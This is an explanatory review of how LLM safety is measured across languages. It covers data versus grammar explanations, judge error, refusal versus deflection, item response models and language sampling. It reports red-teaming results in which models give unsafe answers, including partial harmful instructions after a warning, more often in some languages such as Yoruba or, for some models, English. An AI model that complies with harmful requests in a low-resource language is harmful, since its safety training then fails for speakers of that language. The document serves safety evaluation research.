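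Arnett and Bergen then asked whether the amounts of training data were really equal. Computers store a Latin letter in one byte and a Khmer letter in three, and languages also differ in how many letters they need to express the same content. The *byte premium* of a language is the number of bytes it needs for a text divided by the number English needs for the same text, and it can be as high as 5. A second set of models, called Goldfish, had received more text in languages with a high byte premium. Their average perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 143.6 for agglutinative languages and 132.6 for fusional ones. The difference was not significant (*p* = 0.077), and Arnett and Bergen attributed the original gap to differences in the amount of data.

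That goes further than the numbers allow. A *p*-value of 0.077 implies a 95% interval for the gap of roughly −1 to 23 points, so the second set of models could still have a substantial gap. (The paper's printed *t* of 1.180 doesn't match its *p*-value, and is probably a misprint for 1.780.)

Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, made a more basic criticism. They listed six things that such studies need to control:

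- the set of languages
- how researchers group the languages
- the method for splitting text into tokens
- the size of the token vocabulary relative to the training data
- the kind of text
- the measure of performance

Between the two sets of models, the vocabulary grew from 32,000 to 50,000 tokens, and the training text and languages also changed. Only three languages appeared in the tests of all three explanations that Arnett and Bergen examined. Any of these changes could have narrowed the gap.

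Perplexity is hard to compare across languages. Poelman and colleagues describe a Spanish sentence that a translator could render as either "Do you know how to play chess" or "Can you play chess". Both are correct, but one may be easier for a model to predict, so the choice of translation can decide whether the English or the Spanish model looks better.

They also question whether byte premium reflects data rather than structure. Agglutinative languages tend to have longer words, which take more bytes. If a language's structure makes its texts longer, a model learns less content from the same number of bytes, and correcting for byte premium removes part of the effect of structure. The same result could then support either explanation.

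Poelman and colleagues have shown that the evidence doesn't settle whether word structure makes languages harder for models. They suggest that agglutinative languages leave a model with more equally likely choices for the next token. Finnish, Hungarian and Estonian scored highest on their measures of this choice among 21 European languages, but the researchers did not test whether the measures predict model performance.

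In a broader review, Shani and colleagues conclude that gaps between languages rarely reflect intrinsic difficulty. The gaps often shrink when researchers equalise how they split text into tokens, how they encode it and how much content the model sees. This conclusion relies partly on Arnett and Bergen, so it is subject to some of the same uncertainty. Shani and colleagues also stress that distance between languages can matter even if no language is hard in itself, because learning one language can interfere with learning a very different one in the same model. For safety, this distance is more relevant than intrinsic difficulty, because developers do most safety training in English and rely on it to carry over to other languages.

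Newer studies of grammar give mixed evidence on whether training data or language structure matters more. In *BLiMPPI* (2026), accuracy rose with crawl share in the Aya, Llama and Qwen models but not in Gemma and Apertus, whose developers report more balanced training data. If structure were the main cause, Gemma and Apertus should have had trouble with the same languages as the other models. But the model families differ in many other ways. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that languages with typical structures shared internal mechanisms for handling grammar most widely, and that the amount of training text made little difference. That study estimated training data by counting documents in a public web collection, so a poor estimate could have hidden some of the effect of data.

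### A test closer to safety

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, trained models to prefer non-toxic over toxic continuations of English texts, then measured whether toxicity, such as insults and threats, also fell in 16 other languages. The change in toxicity in those languages directly measures how well a form of safety training carries over from English. It differs from an unsafe-response rate because the models were continuing texts rather than answering harmful requests.

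The table gives rank correlations between the change in toxicity and four properties of each language. A negative value means toxicity fell more in languages with more text or greater similarity to English.

| Model | Crawl share | Similar grammar | Shared tokens | Similar sentence representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, base | −0.60 | −0.57 | −0.59 | −0.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | −0.30 | −0.25 | −0.14 | −0.22 |
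| Llama 3.1, base | −0.44 | −0.09 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1, instruction-tuned | −0.40 | −0.24 | −0.29 | −0.20 |
| Aya 23 | −0.12 | −0.01 | −0.35 | −0.28 |
| Aya Expanse | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

Neplenbroek and colleagues report significant correlations with crawl share for all but the Aya models, and no significant correlations with grammar, language family or location. They conclude that the amount of training data best explains the differences. The Llama base model fits this conclusion well, but the Gemma base model has almost the same correlation with all four properties. Its correlation is −0.60 with crawl share and −0.57 with grammar, so it provides no evidence against an effect of grammar.

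The significance tests also look too favourable. With 16 languages, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.50 in magnitude to be significant at the 0.05 level, so −0.40 and −0.44 should not be significant unless the tests used several observations per language. The 95% interval for −0.44 runs from about −0.77 to 0.07. Dutch is also hard to explain, because it is close to English and makes up more than 1% of the crawl, yet its toxicity fell relatively little. The study provides some support for the data explanation, but not enough to rule out language structure.

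### Weak measures of training data

Controlling for the amount of training text requires a good measure of it, and the number of speakers is a particularly poor one. Basque has fewer than a million speakers and Swahili has tens of millions, but Basque has the larger share of Common Crawl, partly because schools, media and public institutions use the language. A researcher who controlled for speaker numbers would count Swahili as the better-resourced language and might attribute any weakness in a model's Swahili performance to grammar.

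Another problem is that Joshi's classes depend partly on Wikipedia page counts, which computer-written articles can inflate. Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, has one of the largest Wikipedias because a computer program wrote most of its articles. Researchers still use these classes when nothing better is available. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, used them because the developers of its models had not published how much training text they used in each language.

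Crawl share is closer to what models learn from, but its errors are systematic. Enevoldsen and colleagues point out that web collections in low-resource languages contain a smaller proportion of usable text and more pages in the wrong language. The gap in useful text is therefore probably wider than the gap in crawl share.

Even random error in measuring training data can make closeness to English appear to affect safety when it doesn't. Suppose safety depends only on the true amount of training text, which has a correlation of 0.89 with closeness to English. Suppose also that 80% of the variation in measured crawl share reflects the true amount and 20% is random error. A regression on measured share and closeness will then attribute 51% of the effect to share and 49% to closeness, with both measured in standard deviations. This happens because closeness contains information about the true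 amount of text that the crawl measure missed. Adding more languages would narrow the intervals around these estimates without correcting them.

A regression can also attribute too much to scarce training data when language structure is the real cause but the measure of linguistic distance is poor. The measure may be poor when a database lacks most of its values for low-resource languages. When two predictors are highly correlated, the more accurately measured one tends to pick up some of the other's effect.

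Researchers can avoid some of these errors by studying open models, whose developers publish what the models were trained on. In Enevoldsen and colleagues' mathematics tests, the average advantage of English over other languages was 41.7 for Olmo 2 and 25.0 for Olmo 3, both trained mostly on English. It was 7.0 for EuroLLM, which had about half its training text in English. Apertus, with 40% English by their figures, did worse in English than in other languages. These results broadly fit the explanation that scarce training data causes the gaps. However, one Apertus model scored only 23% in English when 75% would be expected from its size, so something other than the share of English in training must also have affected the result.

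### Controlling for a consequence of scarce data

Adding control variables can bias the estimated effect of scarce training text on safety. If scarce text causes a problem and that problem causes unsafe answers, controlling for the problem removes part of the effect from the estimate.

Developers usually build a model's token list from its training text, so words in poorly represented languages break into more tokens. Guo and colleagues found that Chinese needed 3.8 tokens per word with LLaMA-2's list and only 1.6 with Baichuan2's. The script was the same, so the difference must come from how the developers built the lists, probably from the balance of languages in their training text.

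Suppose that ten times more text lowers the unsafe-response rate by 4 points, 3 from better tokenization and 1 from everything else. A regression that controls for tokens per word would give a slope of −1 for each tenfold increase in text. That slope correctly estimates the effect of more text when tokenization stays the same, but it understates the full 4-point reduction that more text would produce.

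Similarity to English inside the model raises the same issue. Neplenbroek and colleagues compared crawl share with the similarity between a model's representations of English sentences and of their translations. The two explanations may be linked, because more text in a language may help a model represent that language's sentences like English ones, which may help English safety training carry over. Similarity could then predict safety better than crawl share does, even if the amount of text were the original cause.

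Controlling for a language's similarity to English inside the model can also introduce new bias. If two languages are equally similar to English, the one with less training text must have become so in some other way, perhaps through extra training by the developer. If that training also included examples of refusals, the model would be unusually safe in that language for the amount of text it had. The regression would then understate the harm of scarce text and could even make scarcity look beneficial.

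Leaving out tokenization is only a partial solution, because tokenization also depends on structure and script. In Enevoldsen and colleagues' sample, tokens per word correlated at 0.8 with structural distance from English, and they caution that their distance effect therefore includes part of the effect of tokenization. Researchers who want the total effect of training text should control for language family, structure and other conditions that existed before training, and leave out tokenization, internal similarity and the model's general ability in the language. They can then report a second analysis that includes the omitted variables to study how the effect comes about.

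### Experiments that vary the training data

Developers can change how much text a model learns from in Yoruba, German or Japanese, though not the structure of those languages. Removing text from a well-resourced language is often easier than finding more in a poorly resourced one. Researchers could train one model on a normal mixture of text and another on the same mixture with German cut to the level of Yoruba, then give both the same safety training. If German became about as unsafe as Yoruba, scarce text would be enough to explain the gap. If German stayed much safer, something else would have to explain the rest of the gap, such as distance from English or the quality of the Yoruba translations. Repeating the experiment with Japanese would show whether scarcity does more harm in a language distant from English.

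Building a new token list for each mixture would measure the total effect of scarce text, while keeping one list would exclude the part that comes from tokenization. The researchers would also have to replace the missing German text, and the replacement could affect the results. Models trained on the same data can differ by chance, so each mixture needs several training runs.

Poelman and colleagues propose a similar experiment for the dispute over byte premiums. For each language, researchers would train two models with the same architecture and token list, one on a fixed number of bytes and the other on that number multiplied by the byte premium. Comparing the two models within each language would isolate the effect of the extra text.

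*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) used matched training to study the side effects of safety training, measured with over-refusal tests. It started from the base model Qwen3-8B and balanced the ordinary instruction data across six languages, so an English-heavy mixture at this stage could not cause the differences between languages. The matched comparison model received 20,000 more ordinary examples and no safety data. This design isolates the effect of safety training, but it can't show the effect of unequal pretraining data, because the base model had already learned from unequal amounts of text in the six languages.

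A smaller experiment could test whether more text would make an existing model safer in a particular language. Researchers could train four versions of the model: one with extra ordinary Swahili text, one with examples of refusals in Swahili, one with both and one with neither, replacing whatever was missing with the same amount of English material. Comparing the versions' unsafe-response rates in Swahili would show which kind of data reduces the rate and whether the two work better together. Repeating the experiment in languages at different distances from English would show how far the results apply beyond Swahili.

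## When the same score means different things in different languages

Comparing unsafe-response rates across languages assumes *measurement equivalence*, which means that a rate of 10% means the same thing in Swahili as in English. When this holds, a model that is equally safe in two languages gets the same score in both, apart from sampling error. It fails if a translation makes a request milder, if the judge makes more mistakes in one language, or if a model gives harmless answers only because it didn't understand the prompts. Any of these can produce a difference that looks like a gap in safety, and testing more prompts won't remove it.

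*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for comparing attack success rates. Conceptual coherence requires that the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing, and measurement validity requires that each rate measures its quantity accurately. The paper discusses comparisons between models and between attack methods, but both conditions also apply to comparisons between languages.

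Conceptual coherence can fail when researchers collect several answers to each prompt. Some report the share of answers that are unsafe, while others count a prompt as a failure if any of its answers is unsafe. Suppose that in one language a tenth of the prompts always draw an unsafe answer and the rest never do, while in another each answer has a 10% chance of being unsafe, whatever the prompt. The share of unsafe answers is 10% in both languages. But with ten answers per prompt, the share of prompts with at least one unsafe answer is 10% in the first language and about 65% in the second. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of difference between real languages, with answers to the same prompt varying more in low-resource languages.

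### How a judge's mistakes create a gap

Suppose a model's true unsafe-response rate is *u*. The judge catches a share *t* of the unsafe answers and wrongly labels a share *f* of the safe ones as unsafe. The rate that the researcher observes is, on average:

Observed rate = *t* × *u* + *f* × (1 − *u*)

In this invented example, the model is equally safe in both languages and the judge is equally good at catching unsafe answers:

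| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| True unsafe-response rate | 5% | 5% |
| Share of unsafe answers caught | 90% | 90% |
| Share of safe answers mislabelled | 1% | 6% |
| Unsafe answers caught, per 1,000 answers | 45 | 45 |
| False alarms, per 1,000 answers | 9.5 | 57 |
| Observed rate | about 5.5% | 10.2% |

The model appears almost twice as unsafe in language B. False alarms have such a large effect because 95% of the answers are safe, so even a small error rate among them produces many mislabelled answers. Nobody would notice the problem from the judge's overall accuracy, which is 98.6% in language A and 93.8% in language B.

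Judge errors can also hide a real gap. If the true rate in a third language were 10%, and the judge caught only 45% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 1% of safe ones, the observed rate would be 5.4%, about the same as in language A. Equal accuracy does not make observed rates comparable either. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the observed rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system.

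A researcher who knows *t* and *f* for each language can reverse the formula:

*u* = (observed rate − *f*)/(*t* − *f*)

This gives 5% for both A and B. But people have to label a sample of answers in each language to estimate *t* and *f*, and small samples make those estimates very uncertain. If the 6% was estimated from 100 safe answers, the corrected rate for language B would have a 95% interval from roughly 0% to 10%, no matter how many prompts the researcher tested. With 1,000 safe answers, the interval would run from about 3.3% to 6.7%.

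Few studies of multilingual or low-resource settings have examined AI judges. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found 650 papers on language processing that mentioned such judges, but only 33 used them to evaluate text in these settings. Most of the 33 relied on a single judge.

An AI judge's errors are likely to vary by language. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government AI safety institutes tested two models in ten languages and had people check the AI judge's labels. The models tended to avoid direct refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where bluntness can seem impolite. A judge that expects an English-style refusal might mistake these answers for compliance. In Cantonese, Malay, Telugu and some other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then partial harmful instructions,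 which a judge could mistake for a refusal.

### Refusing and failing to understand

Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, gave off-topic answers and failures to understand a label of their own, *deflected*. They tested models in English and seven African languages, using prompts that native speakers had corrected after machine translation. These are the averages for 16 models, leaving out isiXhosa because some of its results were missing:

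| Label | English | Six African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 15.8% | 17.2% |
| Refused | 78.1% | 62.7% |
| Deflected | 6.1% | 20.1% |

A researcher who looked only at refusals would conclude that the models were much less safe in the African languages, but the average rate of unsafe answers was almost the same as in English. That average combines large changes in both directions. Claude Haiku 4.5's unsafe-response rate rose from 13.9% in English to 32.6% in the African languages, while Grok-4's fell from 23.1% to 9.0%.

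Native speakers also labelled five models' answers to the same 50 harmful prompts in each of six languages. The last column below leaves out deflected answers.

| Language | Refused | Unsafe | Deflected | Unsafe, leaving out deflected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 61.6% | 29.2% | 9.2% | 32% |
| Hausa | 42.8% | 47.6% | 9.6% | 53% |
| Chichewa | 36.4% | 41.6% | 22.0% | 53% |
| Yoruba | 26.8% | 34.4% | 38.8% | 56% |
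| Igbo | 26.8% | 22.0% | 51.2% | 45% |
| Amharic | 15.2% | 21.6% | 63.2% | 59% |

Amharic has the lowest unsafe-response rate of the six languages, but the highest when deflected answers are excluded. The rate across all answers better measures how often these models give harmful answers now. The rate without deflected answers gives a rough idea of what might happen if the models understood more prompts, although the prompts they already understand may not be typical. On Amharic prompts written for African settings, deflections fell from 50.2% with Grok-3 to 27.4% with the newer Grok-4.3, while unsafe answers rose from 13.1% to 18.4%.

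Akinode and colleagues found that, among the languages written in the Latin alphabet, those with more resources generally had fewer unsafe and deflected answers. Amharic doesn't fit this pattern, as it has about as many resources as Hausa but far more deflected answers. Akinode and colleagues suggest that the main reason is its script, because models split Ethiopic text into many small tokens. This is plausible, but Amharic is the only language in the test with a non-Latin script, so anything else unusual about it could also explain the result. Testing Tigrinya, which uses the same script, would provide some more evidence.

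The AI judge, GPT-4.1, also agreed with the human majority least often in Amharic, on 57% of answers compared with 80% in Swahili. These percentages can't be used to correct the unsafe-response rates because they don't separate false alarms from missed unsafe answers. The ranking of languages by agreement depends on the judge. Two other judges, Gemini 3.5 and Opus 5, agreed with people slightly more often in Hausa than in Swahili.

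Researchers who recognise unintelligible answers still have to decide whether to include them in the total. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o labelled 129 of a model's Swahili answers unsafe, 88 safe and 94 invalid. The unsafe-response rate is 41% if the total includes invalid answers and 59% if it doesn't. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the rates are 42% and 55%. Neither judge found any invalid answers in English, so this choice changes the gap between Swahili and English but not the English rate.

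### The choice of prompts

The gap between English and other languages can also depend on where the prompts come from. *TukaBench* includes translations of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a well-known English collection, and 343 new requests about African settings. These are the unsafe-response rates for four of the models, with averages over all seven African languages:

| Model | JailbreakBench, English | JailbreakBench, African languages | New prompts, English | New prompts, African languages |
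|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 0% | 19.3% | 22.2% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o | 3.0% | 15.0% | 23.6% | 26.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0% | 18.3% | 23.3% | 21.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0% | 4.4% | 19.8% | 12.2% |

All four models look safer in English on the JailbreakBench prompts, but three of them look less safe in English on the new ones. One possible reason is that developers have trained their models to refuse the well-known English prompts or similar ones. Another is that Akinode and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to remove new prompts that it refused easily. They did this while the prompts were still in English, which probably raised the English rates more than the others.

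The translators also replaced places and institutions in the new prompts with local ones. This makes the requests more realistic, but a request about a Nigerian exam and one about a Kenyan exam no longer test quite the same thing. Vij and colleagues also recommend adapting prompts to each culture, but acknowledge that even completely rewriting them may not make them equivalent.

### Refusal as a weak signal in Yoruba

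Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues measured harm and comprehension separately in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (October 2026). They gave six models 400 harmful prompts in each of three languages: English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English. Native speakers scored about 120 answers for each model in each language.

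| Model | Refused, English | Refused, Yoruba | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, Yoruba | Understood, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% | 55% | 13% | 6% | 92% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 47% | 1% | 18% | 41% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 0% | 16% | 31% | 31% |
| Qwen3 32B | 34% | 1% | 13% | 1% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 0% | 34% | 11% | 8% |
| Aya 101 | 5% | 0% | 60% | 25% | 28% |

GPT-4o Mini and Qwen3 32B both refused 1% of Yoruba prompts, but GPT-4o Mini's unsafe-response rate was 41% and Qwen's was 1%. Qwen understood only 8% of the prompts, so its low rate is not evidence of good safety training. GPT-4o Mini's result is more worrying because it understood most of the Yoruba prompts, and its unsafe-response rate was 23 percentage points higher than in English, with a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 34 points if the answers are independent.

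Anyanwu and colleagues also correlated refusal rates with unsafe-response rates across the six models. The correlation was −0.84 in English, −0.97 in Pidgin and −0.41 in Yoruba, which they took as a sign that refusal rates are a weaker indicator of safety in Yoruba. Six models are too few to establish that the correlations differ. The 95% interval for the Yoruba correlation runs from about −0.92 to 0.60, and the correlation depends almost entirely on Gemini, the only model that refused more than 1% of the Yoruba prompts. Better evidence for their conclusion is that the other five models almost never refused Yoruba prompts but had very different unsafe-response rates.

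The comprehension scores also have problems. GPT-4o Mini scored 50% for comprehension in English and 72% in Yoruba. It refused 47% of the English prompts, so the annotators may have counted its refusals as failures to understand. They can't have done the same for Gemini, which refused 69% of English prompts and scored 98% for comprehension. Llama 3.1 8B's Yoruba answers were unsafe more often than they showed understanding, perhaps because it sometimes just repeated the prompt. A comprehension score helps in interpreting an unsafe-response rate, but it also needs to mean the same thing for every model and language.

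### An item response model of safety

*Item response theory* comes from psychological and educational testing. It estimates the ability of the people taking a test together with the difficulty of the questions. Zhang and colleagues applied it to safety in a study published in May 2026, treating each model as a test-taker, each harmful prompt as a question and each safe answer as a correct one. Their equation for the probability that model *j* answers prompt *i* safely in language *l* is:

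P(safe) = σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼₗ) − (βᵢ + γₗ + τᵢₗ)])

The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. At zero the probability is 50%, and it rises towards 100% as the number increases.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θⱼ | The model's general level of safety |
| δⱼₗ | How much safer (positive) or less safe (negative) this model is in the language than in English |
| βᵢ | How hard the prompt is to answer safely in English |
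| γₗ | How much the language adds to the difficulty of every prompt, for every model |
| τᵢₗ | How much extra difficulty this prompt has in this language |
| αᵢ | The prompt's *discrimination*, or how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones |

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all zero there. Suppose a prompt has α = 2 and β = 0.3, and a model has θ = 1.5. In English, the number inside σ is 2 × (1.5 − 0.3) = 2.4, which gives an 8% chance of an unsafe answer. In a language with δ = −0.2 and γ = 0.2, the number is 2 × (1.3 − 0.5) = 1.6, and the chance rises to 17%. If this prompt also has τ = 1 in that language, the chance becomes 60%.

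A prompt with a nonzero τ shows *differential item functioning*, meaning that it is harder or easier in one language than in another even for equally safe models. Test designers have long looked for this in translated exams, where an awkward translation or an unfamiliar cultural reference can make a question harder. It is also common in AI tests. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, compared translated questions with the English originals, allowing for overall differences in difficulty between languages. Of the questions they tested, 48% in a mathematics benchmark and 32% in a general-knowledge benchmark were significantly harder or easier after translation.

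The equation can't be estimated without further assumptions, because adding 1 to every τ in Bengali and subtracting 1 from Bengali's γ would leave every prediction unchanged. Test designers solve this problem with *anchors*, questions that they assume are equally difficult in every group. Zhang and colleagues kept prompts with between 5% and 95% safe answers, then chose as anchors the 40 that showed the least differential item functioning between English and the other languages. They held τ for these anchors very close to zero. For the remaining prompts, they used a *horseshoe prior*, which assumes that most values of τ are near zero but allows a few to be large.

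### Models that were least safe in English

Zhang and colleagues used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages: English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. They tested 61 configurations, each a model with particular settings for how randomly it picks words. They collected ten answers per prompt from each configuration, about 1.9 million in total, and used GPT-5.2 to judge them.

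English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Grok's average unsafe-response rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models more often had their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese. When the researchers refitted the equation with each of the other nine languages as the reference, English was still the least safe language for 19 to 22 configurations.

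Failure to understand the prompts probably doesn't explain Grok's results. An AI model identified answers in four languages that showed Grok hadn't understood the prompt. Without those answers, the unsafe-response rates were 22.3% in English, 16.1% in Javanese, 15.0% in Swahili and 12.5% in Bengali. About 30% of the Javanese answers would have to be failures of understanding to close the gap with English, but the check found 4%. However, the check used a narrower definition of misunderstanding than *TukaBench*. Any answer that engaged with the prompt counted as genuine, even if Grok had mistaken a harmful request for a harmless one.

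Judge error doesn't seem able to explain a difference this large either. If Grok's true rate were 22% in both English and Bengali, the judge would have to miss at least 44% of unsafe Bengali answers. The researchers also read 300 prompt-answer pairs from configurations that did worst in English and found the labels correct.

Smaller differences are less certain. The human check covered only 30 answers per language, and the evaluators used Google Translate for several languages. Even if all 30 answers had been safe and the judge had labelled each one correctly, its false-alarm rate could be almost 10%. Three AI judges disagreed on 16.0% of Javanese answers and 9.5% of English ones, so label quality probably varies by language.

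Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on XSafety, another multilingual test, with 53 configurations and one answer per prompt. English was the least safe language for 22 of them, the same number as before, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok configurations on the list. English can therefore be the least safe language on a second set of prompts, but which models are affected depends on the prompts.

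*TukaBench* used different prompts, languages and judges, and its results partly agree. Grok-4 and Grok-4.3 again had higher unsafe-response rates in English than in the African languages, but DeepSeek-3.2's rate was lower in English (11.4%) than in those languages (18.5%).

### Translation errors and what the equation can't separate

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Native speakers who rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali found 40 poor or unintelligible and another 66 with noticeable problems. But six severe mistranslations were among the prompts with the most extreme values of τ. In Bengali, for example, a slang expression for starting a car without its key became a phrase about warming the car, and a word for illegal drugs became a word for medicine. The mistranslated requests are less harmful, so a model may answer them and look less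 safe in Bengali as a result.

Other prompts changed even when they were translated well. Native speakers reviewed 30 well-translated prompts with extreme values of τ and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution that means little elsewhere.

These results suggest that poor translations cause some of the outliers, but they don't show that translation has little effect on differences between languages. The 1% concerns variation among prompts within the same language. If translation made every Bengali prompt slightly milder, including the anchors, the effect would appear in Bengali's γ instead of τ. A judge with a higher false-alarm rate on all Bengali answers would also affect γ instead of τ. Zhang and colleagues interpret γ as how difficult a language is for models to process, but it also includes any measurement error that affects the whole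 language.

The anchors may be unreliable too. In simulations, the selection method worked well when few prompts had differential item functioning or when the shifts went equally in both directions. When half of the prompts became harder in other languages and none became easier, 60% of the chosen anchors were faulty, compared with 50% for a random choice. With shifts that resembled those in the real data, between 2.5% and 27% of the anchors were faulty, depending on how many prompts had shifted. But the researchers took those shifts from their own fitted equation, so this simulation can't fully validate the method.

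The equation also gives each prompt the same discrimination in every language. Dhar and colleagues found that this is a poor assumption for school mathematics questions. They measured how similarly the questions ranked across languages, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (identical). The score was 0.53 for difficulty and only 0.19 for discrimination. Their questions did not test safety, but the result is a reason to check whether Zhang and colleagues' estimates change when discrimination can vary by language.

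### Sixteen base models and ten languages

The 61 configurations come from 16 base models, most of which appear four times with different settings. The correlation between configurations of the same base model was 0.997 for general safety and 0.977 for the language-specific adjustments. Based on the design effect described earlier, 61 configurations with correlations this high provide about as much information as 16 independent ones, so treating them as separate models would be pseudoreplication.

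Zhang and colleagues checked this by fitting the equation to the 16 base models alone. English was the least safe language for six of them, or 38%, compared with 36% of all configurations. Counting some models more than others therefore doesn't explain the percentage, but the evidence comes from six models rather than 22. Even those six aren't fully independent, since four are probably Grok models, which may share training data and safety methods.

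The language effects have the same limitation. With 1.9 million answers, the researchers could estimate them precisely for these ten languages, but there are only nine values of γ besides English, three of them for low-resource languages. The equation includes neither resource level nor language family, so it can't predict γ for a language nobody has tested.

Zhang and colleagues tested the equation's predictions on languages they had left out of the fitting. They measured the probability that the equation ranks a randomly chosen safe answer above a randomly chosen unsafe one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The equation scored 0.875. This shows that the same models and prompts tend to produce unsafe answers in a new language, so the equation can predict which answers are most likely to be unsafe. It doesn't show that the equation can predict how safe models will be in that language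 overall, because the score depends only on how the answers are ranked. The score would still be 0.875 if every predicted probability of an unsafe answer were twice as high as it should be.

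## Choosing languages by typological sampling

Even a safety test with sound translations and reliable labels can cover only a few of the world's languages. How far its results apply to other languages depends on how the researchers chose the ones they tested.

Linguists separate the *universe*, the languages a claim is about, from the *frame*, the list researchers can choose from. For a safety test, the universe might be every language in which someone could write to a model. The frame is much smaller because it includes only languages in which the model has some competence and for which researchers can find people to check the translations and answers.

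### Four types of sample

| Sample | How researchers choose the languages | What the sample can support |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience | They take those with data or translators at hand | Claims about those languages, including counterexamples to a general rule |
| Random | They draw lots from the frame | An estimate of the average over the frame |
| Probability | They look for languages that are as independent of one another as possible | A test of a relationship, such as the one between resource level and safety |
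| Variety | They look for the widest range of structures, including rare ones | A check on whether a result survives in unusual languages |

Linguists use "probability sample" to mean a sample designed to avoid related or neighbouring languages, whereas survey statisticians use it for any sample in which each unit has a known chance of selection. Adding languages improves a random or variety sample, but it can weaken the independence of a probability sample in the linguists' sense, because once the sample has one language from every family, each new language is related to one already in it.

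### Families, genera and continents

The simplest probability sample takes one language from each family. Dryer explains why with an imaginary world of 1,000 languages. One family has 900 languages, all with the verb between subject and object, and ten other families have ten languages each, all with the verb last. Although 90% of the languages put the verb in the middle, ten of the eleven families put it last. Counting families gives better evidence of which word order languages tend to have, because the size of the large family is a historical accident.

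Sampling one language per family gives Indo-European no more places than Basque, which has no known relatives. *A Method of Language Sampling* (1993) therefore gives more places to families whose trees are more diverse internally. Another solution is to sample genera, which, according to the World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS), are meant to be of similar age throughout the world.

Neither method accounts for contact between languages. Dryer examined an earlier sample of 50 languages that was supposed to avoid shared ancestry and shared culture areas, but it contained six Mon-Khmer languages, four of them from mainland Southeast Asia. Dryer suspected that influence across whole continents might make it impossible to find many more than ten independent languages.

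Dryer's own method assumes only that five large areas are independent: Africa, Eurasia, Australia with New Guinea, North America and South America. To test whether languages tend to put the verb last rather than in the middle, Dryer counted the genera with each word order in each area. Verb-last genera outnumbered verb-middle ones in all five, though only by 22 to 21 in Africa. If neither order were more likely, the chance of verb-last leading in all five areas would be (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. This *p*-value of 0.031 applies only if the linguist predicted the direction beforehand; otherwise, a two-sided test gives 0.0625.

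The choice of areas is open to dispute. *Some principles on the use of macro-areas in typological comparison* (Hammarstroem and Donohue, 2014) points out problems with some of the standard ones.

The method is of little use for safety research, because each area would need both high-resource and low-resource languages. Nearly all high-resource languages come from Eurasia. Arabic is an exception, because Dryer groups the Semitic languages with Africa. With only two usable areas, the smallest possible one-sided *p*-value is 1/4.

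### What "typologically diverse" means in practice

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) often describe the languages they study as "typologically diverse". In *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?*, Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues (2024) found 110 papers that made this claim but no shared definition among them. Some papers gave no justification, some counted language families and some cited grammatical features. Most papers that gave a justification described the diversity of their sample only after choosing it.

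The papers used a median of 11 languages. English appeared in 63 papers, German in 60, Russian in 58 and Finnish in 57, while no language of the Americas appeared in more than ten. One paper that claimed diversity used English, French and Spanish. Larger samples were not necessarily more varied. One dataset had 25 languages, but the average distance between them was only typical, partly because it included the closely related Swedish, Danish and Norwegian.

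Ploeger and colleagues then checked whether a skewed choice of languages raises average scores. They took published results from XTREME-R, a collection of multilingual tests, and grouped the languages by how they use prefixes and suffixes. Most languages in every test relied strongly on suffixes. When each group counted equally, the average fell in 21 of 25 combinations of model and test. The largest drop was from 77.3 to 64.9, for a model that matched sentences with their translations.

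More than half of that fall comes from one language, which formed a group by itself and scored 31.3. Without it, the average would be about 71.6. The reweighting shows that the usual average depends heavily on suffixing languages, but it doesn't reliably estimate scores for groups with only one language.

### Averages that favour large families

An average can even reverse a comparison between two methods. *Average Is Not Enough* (Pikuliak and Šimko, 2022) shows this with published results on finding names in text in 41 languages. Method A learned from labelled examples in other languages, and Method B from a few examples in the language itself. Method A had the higher average, 64.5 to 62.1, but more than half of the languages in the sample were Germanic, Italic or Slavic. Method B was better in Arabic, Bengali, Hindi, Indonesian, Tamil, Vietnamese and several others.

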